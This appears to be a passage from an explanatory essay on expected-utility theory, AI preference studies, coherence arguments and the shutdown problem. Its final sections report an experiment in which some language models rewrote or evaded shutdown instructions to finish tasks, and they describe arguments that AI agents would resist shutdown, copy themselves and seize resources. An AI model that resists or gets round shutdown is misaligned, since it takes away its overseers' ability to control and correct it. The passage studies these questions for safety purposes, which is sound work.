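Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested a much wider range of outcomes in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025). They had 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones compare 500 short descriptions, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The proprietary models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, and the open ones included versions of Llama and Qwen.

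In each prompt, the researchers described two outcomes, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. There were 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a sample, concentrating on pairs where the model's preference was still unclear.

They then fitted a utility model to the answers. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), as if the utility were a fresh draw from a bell curve each time. The probability of choosing x over y is

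P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model predicts that x wins about 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the larger models' answers more accurately than the smaller models'. Larger models also had firmer preferences between outcomes, and the utilities they gave to lotteries were closer to the lotteries' expected utilities. To measure transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues picked triples of outcomes at random and calculated the probability that the model's preferences formed a cycle. This probability was below 1 per cent for the largest models.

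This is a low rate, since tossing a coin for every answer would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. But part of the improvement could come from less randomness rather than better rankings. If a model has a transitive ranking of three outcomes but answers each question wrongly 10 per cent of the time, it will produce a cycle about 9 per cent of the time. With the same ranking and a 1 per cent error rate, it will produce a cycle about 1 per cent of the time.

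Random triples are also an easy test, because a model that compares outcomes as different as a kayak, a cut in global poverty and an asteroid strike has little opportunity to form a cycle. Tversky needed closely spaced gambles and preselected students to get clear cycles, and a person who chose in cycles among his gambles could still choose transitively among outcomes that different. The low rate of cycles therefore shows that large models have a broadly consistent order over very different outcomes, but not that they would avoid cycles among options designed to cause them.

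These rankings also only partly predict what models do. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and checked whether each model named the option with the highest utility in its ranking. The largest models did so a little over 60 per cent of the time.

### Wording, order and forced choice

The utilities might reflect the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording the question, renaming the options and putting the question after long passages about software. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. This is good evidence that the answers aren't arbitrary, although a high correlation over hundreds of outcomes can hide reversals between outcomes with similar utilities.

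The effect of option order is harder to dismiss. When GPT-4o had no firm preference between two outcomes, it often chose whichever was labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". For example, GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, and still answered "A" when the options were swapped. It consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000.

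Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. If a model answers "A" in both orders, averaging the two answers gives an even split between the options. They found that utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted new answers much better, which supports their view that a preference for one letter doesn't make the rest of a model's answers meaningless. But it doesn't show that the model is indifferent, because a preferential gap would also produce an even split.

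Small improvements would help to distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences, as they did for Clara's egg and album. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose the money once the offer rose to $3,010. If it still answered "A" in both orders, and kept doing so up to $5,000, that would look more like a gap. Changes to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large to distinguish the two.

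Fitting a utility model largely presupposes completeness, because the language model can't decline to compare two outcomes and the formula gives every outcome an average utility, which puts them all in a single order. That order is transitive by construction, so cycles can show up only as answers that the formula predicts badly. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness, but an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences without being decisive. Forced choices can also make an agent with gaps in its preferences look decisive if it has a fixed way of picking.

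### Models that reason first

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, January 2026) tested language models against all four expected-utility axioms. The models included small open ones such as Qwen3 and Olmo 3. The paper compared models that write out their reasoning before answering with models that answer immediately, and its prompts allowed "Indifferent" as an answer.

For completeness, they asked each question in both orders and counted a violation if the model changed its answer or said it couldn't decide. For transitivity, they asked the model to compare every pair in a set of three options. One set consisted of telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent and letting someone die, and telling the truth with the same result. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a lottery that paid either $30 or $10. They raised the chance of $30 in steps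 of 5 percentage points and checked whether the model switched exactly once. For independence, they checked whether mixing the same third lottery into both options reversed a preference.

Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often, and Tak and colleagues concluded that the other models often fail even basic requirements of rationality. Two differences may explain why *Utility Engineering*, by contrast, found a low rate of cycles. Its largest models were far bigger, and it counts a model that answers "A" in both orders of the options as indifferent, whereas Tak and colleagues count this as a violation of completeness.

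Allowing "Indifferent" helps, but the permitted answers still give a model no way to report that it can't compare two options. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, it wrote that it couldn't tell which was better without knowing the interest rate, and then answered "Indifferent". This looks more like a comparison it couldn't settle than a tie. On another question, it reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" because it had no preferences, but then chose $30 over $20. So the written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what the answer means.

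The continuity and independence prompts also told the models to maximise their monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction and calculates correctly will pass, whatever it would choose otherwise. The completeness and transitivity tests didn't always give a goal, so they are better evidence about a model's own ranking. But wording affects these results too, since telling a model to act as if it felt fear or anger modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms.

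### How a system picks its answer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word. The software can sample from those probabilities or always take the most likely word (greedy selection). Tak and colleagues used greedy selection, which removes random variation but can also create cycles.

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein gives an example in which a model's answers reflect four possible rankings of A, B and C.

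| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

If a language model gives a probability of 0.6 to choosing A over B, 0.6 to B over C and 0.6 to C over A, it always chooses in a cycle under greedy selection. With sampling, its choices vary but satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is 0.8, which is below the limit of 1. The same model would therefore pass Regenwetter and colleagues' test with sampling and fail it with greedy selection.

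If one ranking has more than half of the probability, greedy selection always follows it, so Goldstein goes too far in claiming that the way language models work guarantees intransitive choices. Goldstein's example needs the probability to be spread across several rankings. The low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found suggests that large models usually have one majority ranking, or come close, at least for random triples. Goldstein also accepts that a model might avoid intransitive choices within a single conversation, where its earlier answers are part of the prompt.

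Both studies of language models predate most of the models released in 2026. A harder test for newer models would use Tversky's method, with closely spaced options and many repetitions of each question, and would let the model answer that it can't compare the two options.

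## What do coherence arguments about AI agents establish?

Coherence arguments are meant to predict how advanced AI agents will choose without testing any. According to these arguments, an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility or else follow a *dominated strategy*, a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The theorems cited for this claim don't support it. The one that comes closest applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Competition or training might still give AI agents such preferences, but even then we could predict little about their behaviour without knowing what kinds of things they care about.

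### From taxi rides to resisting shutdown

The argument seems to have started with the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In a talk on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he argued that self-improving AI systems would all come to resemble the rational agents of economics, whether they began as neural networks, theorem-provers or something else. He argued that they would do so by removing their "vulnerabilities", the irrational habits that could waste their resources or destroy them. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms.

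The *Coherence theorems* page on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI, repeats one of his examples. In it, someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, written for Arbital in 2017. He asked why an AI would care about expected utility just because academics like it. He answered that many related theorems reach similar conclusions, and that failing to fit the theory means "visibly shooting yourself in the foot", as when an agent pays a penny to end up with the slice of pizza it started with.

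Thornley, whose policy for agents with gaps came up earlier, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can describe it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we can describe sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximising expected utility.

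People usually go on to say that such agents will seek power and resist shutdown. Omohundro (2008) argued that unless its designers were very careful, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

### What the theorems assume

Several theorems appear in support of the first premise.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it concludes | Are dominated strategies part of it? |
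|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity | The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility | No |
| Savage | Preferences between acts satisfy a longer list of axioms, including the same two | The agent ranks acts by expected utility, with probabilities of its own | No |
| Cox | Degrees of belief obey certain rules | Degrees of belief behave like probabilities | No |
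| Dutch book | The agent prices bets by its degrees of belief | It is open to a guaranteed loss exactly when those degrees of belief break the probability axioms | Yes, but only because of its beliefs |
| Complete class | The agent's preferences are complete and transitive | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Yes |

The first two are representation theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, while Savage derived them from the agent's preferences between acts. An act can have a different outcome in each state of the world, as carrying an umbrella does in rain and sunshine. If the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, we can give each state s a probability p(s) and each outcome a utility, so that the value of an act x is

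Σ p(s) u(x(s)).

Neither theorem tells us what happens to an agent that violates the axioms. It might lose money or it might not.

Cox's theorem is about beliefs and doesn't mention preferences. Dutch book arguments involve losses, but the losses come from inconsistent degrees of belief. Suppose an agent is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 60 per cent confident that it won't. The agent will pay 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains and another 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it doesn't, so it spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whether or not it rains. The agent can avoid this loss by making its two degrees of belief add up to 100 per cent, but it could do that and still have cyclic preferences between curry, pasta and soup.

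The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved, comes closest to what the argument needs. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. In a simple example of the theorem, an agent can stake $1 on how a coin will land, and it receives $3 if it is right. The agent doesn't know whether the coin is fair, and its utility equals the dollars it gains.

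| Policy | Utility if heads | Utility if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 2 | −1 |
| Bet on tails | −1 | 2 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 |
| Pick one of the two bets at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither bet dominates passing, because each does worse than passing if it loses. But picking a bet at random does dominate passing, since its expected utility is 0.5 however the coin lands. Passing is also not the best policy for any probability p of heads. Betting on heads has an expected utility of 3p − 1, and betting on tails has an expected utility of 2 − 3p. These add up to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5.

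We can plot each policy as a point, with its utility on heads on one axis and its utility on tails on the other. The undominated policies lie on the straight line between the two bets, and all of them maximise expected utility if heads has a probability of one half. The general proof works the same way. If nothing dominates a policy, we can draw a line through its point (or a flat surface, if there are more than two circumstances) with no available policy on the far side. The slope of the line gives the probabilities for which the policy is best.

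The proof needs random policies because, without them, no policy would dominate passing, yet passing would not be best under any probabilities. The proof looks circular because we used expected utility to value the random policy. The AI researcher John Wentworth thinks it is less circular than that, because the theorem starts from probabilities that the agent creates by randomising and derives probabilities about the world. That is true, but the agent has a reason to prefer the random policy to passing only if it already cares about averages over its own random draws.

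A more serious limitation is that we need a number for every policy in every circumstance before we can plot anything. Suppose one bet paid Clara the Fabergé egg and the other paid her the wedding album. She has a gap between them, so giving each a single number would misrepresent her preferences. Without those numbers, we can't draw the line or find the probabilities. The theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, so it can't be a reason to expect them.

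The theorem also applies to imperfect agents. Suppose that no policy, random ones included, beats the agent's policy by more than some small amount in every circumstance at once. Then there are probabilities for which the agent's policy comes within that amount of the best expected utility. For example, the random policy beats passing by 0.5 on both heads and tails, and if the two are equally likely, the expected utility of passing is exactly 0.5 below the best possible.

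### Is there a coherence theorem?

In 2023 Thornley concluded that the first premise is false, because none of these theorems establishes what the premise claims. He also found two mistakes in Omohundro's derivation: Omohundro ignored both completeness and continuity. Ignoring completeness led Omohundro to confuse acyclicity with transitivity and to think that every transitive ranking puts all the options in order. Omohundro based his argument for independence on one by the economist Jerry Green, who assumed all the other axioms and claimed to offer only "a qualified bolstering" of independence.

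Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. But these arguments rely on disputed assumptions such as decision-tree separability, and an agent with gaps in its preferences can escape the pumps by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a small theorem. Let A(1, 2) be the amount of money an agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to move. Assume that nobody can pump money out of the agent, meaning that it would never pay a positive total for a series of moves that returns it to the world where it started. Then if the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, someone would have to pay it to move from world 3 to world 1.

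The proof takes one step. If nobody had to pay the agent for the last move, A(3, 1) would be zero or more. Then

A(1, 2) + A(2, 3) + A(3, 1) > 0,

so the agent would have paid to go round in a circle, which contradicts the assumption.

Shah called this theorem "fairly boring", but it does show that the absence of money pumps implies something about an agent's preferences. Thornley replied that it implies only that the preferences are acyclic, and that expected utility requires them to be transitive.

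| Move | What the agent would pay | Reverse move | What the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 to world 2 | £1 | World 2 to world 1 | −£1 |
| World 2 to world 3 | £1 | World 3 to world 2 | −£1 |
| World 1 to world 3 | −£1 | World 3 to world 1 | −£2 |

This agent never loses money overall by returning to the world it started in, so nobody can money-pump it. It strictly prefers world 2 to world 1, and world 3 to world 2. But it doesn't prefer world 3 to world 1, because someone would have to pay it £1 to move directly from world 1 to world 3. It won't move from world 3 to world 1 for free either, so it seems to have a preferential gap between the two.

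Shah acknowledged that his theorem takes completeness for granted, because A gives a price for every move. To rule out the example, the price of each move must also be the exact opposite of the price of reversing it. If it always is, Shah's assumption implies full transitivity. But someone who is reluctant to trade in either direction, as the students with mugs and chocolate bars seemed to be, doesn't have opposite prices. So Shah's theorem relies heavily on completeness, as Gustafsson's argument for transitivity does.

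Yudkowsky replied that Thornley had overlooked the difference between representation theorems and coherence theorems. He claimed that adding two money pumps to the complete class theorem would produce a coherence theorem. The first would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade around the cycle. The second would apply to an agent with a preferential gap between two options. Yudkowsky would swap the options in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, and he expected the agent not to object, since it has no preference either way.

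The first pump again shows only that the agent should avoid cycles. The second works only if the agent accepts the swap, and an agent with a gap can refuse it, as Clara could.

Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, doesn't fit expected utility theory, and isn't dominated. He pointed out that a rock isn't dominated, but only because it doesn't want anything. Thornley thought the rock was a poor comparison because we can describe it as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete.

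Someone else in the discussion gave a better example, an agent that collects apples and bananas and prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. The agent also follows Thornley's policy about options it has turned down. It could be very good at collecting fruit. It needn't turn down free money, because it can have a preferential gap between an apple and a banana and still prefer a banana with $10,000 to an apple.

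An agent like this can behave differently from a utility maximiser, even one that picks its utility function at random from a family and then follows it. An agent that had picked a function ranking bananas above apples would pay a little to make a banana more likely, but an agent with a gap need not. Proposals for making AI agents accept shutdown depend on this difference.

The rest of the dispute is mostly about wording. Shah and Thornley agree that the complete class theorem shows roughly that an agent with complete and transitive preferences is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can describe it as maximising expected utility. Shah thinks summaries can leave out the condition that preferences are complete and transitive, because nobody lists every condition when they summarise a theorem in English. He accepts that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but finds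 that sense odd.

Thornley seems to be right that the omission matters. When we summarise a theorem, we can skip conditions that readers would grant anyway, but completeness and transitivity are two of the four axioms the argument is meant to support.

### Will real agents be coherent?

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires the axioms. The conclusion of the AI argument is a prediction that advanced agents will satisfy them. This prediction could be false even if every money pump worked, because an agent with irrational preferences might never meet anyone who exploits them.

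*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2021) describes what would have to happen for an agent to correct its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. First, it has to notice the cycle, which may be hard if its preferences are not written down anywhere. Second, the risk of losing something must be large enough to be worth its attention. Third, it has to see a loss as a reason to change. It could instead conclude that losing money through a series of trades was good, since each trade was good. Finally, it must be able to change its preferences.

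Developers could make the change instead. But they would mainly want the agent's preferences to match their own, and might have little additional reason to make the agent coherent. Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, though it may often be too weak to matter.

Competition could have a similar effect without any agent deciding to change. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a coherence theorem that assumes all four axioms. To explain why real agents might behave as the theorem describes, Levine points out that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade round a cycle, so over time competition may favour agents that don't. He adds that developers mostly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward and so gives them an explicit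 objective.

The point about competition seems reasonable for preference cycles that other agents exploit. It gives much less reason to expect completeness, because an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to lose anything. The point about training is also limited, since Levine notes that agents often don't adopt the reward as their own goal, especially in situations that differ from their training.

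Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of the related idea that training will penalise sure losses and so eliminate agents that suffer them. The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded that the argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility because it will avoid exploitation fails.

Thinking about real agents can also strengthen the case for transitivity. Thornley's defence of gaps assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming. This assumption is fair if we're asking whether the agent's preferences are irrational, but real agents often don't know what they will be offered next.

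Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It chooses C over A. Someone then unexpectedly offers it B in exchange for C and a penny, and then A in exchange for B and a penny. If it accepts both offers, it has paid two pence for A, which it could have had for nothing. It could avoid this by following Thornley's policy, but then it would have to keep C even though it prefers B. Thornley accepted that cases like this may give us some reason to expect advanced agents to have transitive preferences.

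Mazeika and colleagues found a low rate of preference cycles in large language models. This fits the idea that some pressure towards coherence exists, but their method couldn't show whether the models have gaps in their preferences.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah points out that even if AI agents do end up maximising expected utility, we can infer very little from this if an agent's utility can depend on the whole history of the world. For any behaviour, we can write down a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to every other history. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches forever maximises a function like this, and so does a robot that takes taxis in circles round San Francisco Bay.

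In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace describes a traveller who pays for flights and ends up back at home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped her, but she wouldn't be worried, because she wanted the trip. Grace then sets out Shah's argument that any behaviour we could observe is consistent with maximising expected utility. On this argument, we learn nothing about how an agent will behave from knowing that it maximises expected utility. In particular, we can't infer that it will pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

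The same problem arose with Maurice, whose preference cycle also disappeared once we described the outcomes in more detail. To predict what an AI will do, we need to know which differences between outcomes it cares about.

Thornley's side of the debate also has to restrict which utility functions count. If we allow utility functions over whole histories, an agent with gaps in its preferences maximises one too, so it can't serve as an example of an agent that doesn't. Thornley (EJT on the forum LessWrong) says that we should hold the objects of preference fixed when we ask whether an agent maximises expected utility. With the objects fixed, an agent with cyclic preferences that avoids the pump by sticking to a plan doesn't fit the theory either, because it may choose B over A− in the middle of the plan but would choose A− over B if they were the only options it had ever had.

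Wentworth suggests judging agents by resources we have some reason to care about, such as money or energy. An agent that could have had more of all of them is wasteful, even if its behaviour maximises some strange preference over histories. But he admits that a powerful agent might produce vast amounts of resources and then use them inefficiently. He also thinks that none of the classic theorems shows that powerful agents maximise expected utility, partly because nobody has yet given a good mathematical definition of a powerful agent. He starts from the idea that a powerful agent can push distant parts of the world into a small range of states, and argues that doing this is equivalent to maximising some utility function over those parts.

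Grace thinks some utility functions are more likely than others. An AI system with preferences will probably start out caring about fairly normal things, such as money, points or clicks. If it then becomes more coherent, it will probably want much the same things, only more consistently. Suppose it is at first indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than wanting something unrelated to balls.

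An agent that becomes more coherent should also waste less effort, as a company would if its new chief executives stopped undoing everything their predecessors did. So it will usually look more goal-directed. This is plausible, but it assumes that the agent already has something like goals. Shah agrees that there are good arguments for expecting AI to have goals, but says that coherence arguments are not among them.

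A similar problem arises when we try to predict that agents will seek power. Tarsney assumes for the sake of argument that an agent maximises expected utility, and represents our ignorance of its goals by choosing its utility function at random. He finds some truth in the idea that most goals make power useful. But we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. He thinks the prediction is more useful for agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

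### Agents that accept shutdown

Completeness has practical consequences for the *shutdown problem*, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise does its work well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that asking for the next task would shut them down. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes rewrote or got round the shutdown instructions so that they could finish the tasks.

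Thornley has proved that useful agents with complete and transitive preferences will often care whether the shutdown button gets pressed. To be useful, an agent has to prefer some results to others. Suppose it strictly prefers plan A+ to plan A. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A, then by transitivity it prefers A+ to shutdown, so it may try to keep people from pressing the button. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A+, it prefers shutdown to A, so it may try to get people to press the button. It can't be indifferent between shutdown and both plans, because transitivity would then make it indifferent between A+ and A.

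An agent with preferential gaps can prefer A+ to A and still have no preference between shutdown and either of them. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent could care a great deal about doing its job well while it is running, yet be unwilling to give up anything to make an early shutdown more or less likely.

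He thinks this would be easier to teach than a rule against manipulating shutdown, since what counts as manipulation depends on complicated human preferences. The training would still work only if the agent applied what it learned to new situations. The agent also might not cooperate, since its preferential gap alone wouldn't stop it from blocking the button if it could do so without giving anything up.

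In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, looked for a formula for an agent that would accept shutdown and didn't find one. Thornley thinks they failed because coherence arguments had persuaded them that they had to consider only complete preferences. If he is right, leaving out the first clause of the theorem made a promising approach look hopeless. He doesn't claim that agents with gaps in their preferences would be safe in general, or that ordinary training would produce them.

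Benavoli and colleagues also argue that safety requires incomplete preferences, but they mean the preferences of the human the AI is trying to help. In their model, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or let the human decide. Suppose the human cares about two things, such as convenience and taste, and can't compare some of the options. If we force her to choose anyway, she may give more weight to convenience one day and to taste the next. The robot then sees her reverse her choices and treats her as unreliable. If it is also certain what she wants, it will never let her decide.

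Developers often train language models on forced choices, in which people must say which of two answers is better. Benavoli and colleagues want to let people say they can't compare the answers. In their model, a robot that learns from such reports always has good reason to let a rational human decide.

For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues use a different method. The robot compares plans first by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and only then by how well they do the task. A fixed bonus for obeying might not be enough, because with enough tasks the robot's gains could exceed it. An infinite bonus would give every obedient plan infinite utility, so the robot couldn't choose between them.

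This is how the bread-first shopper ranked bundles, and the robot's preferences can also be complete and transitive. They violate continuity, since no improvement in the task can make up for any loss of obedience. A strict priority like this causes difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues mention a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else and refuses to drive out for coffee because there is always a small chance of a fatal accident. They think that obeying a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty, but they leave open how to build the priority into a real system.
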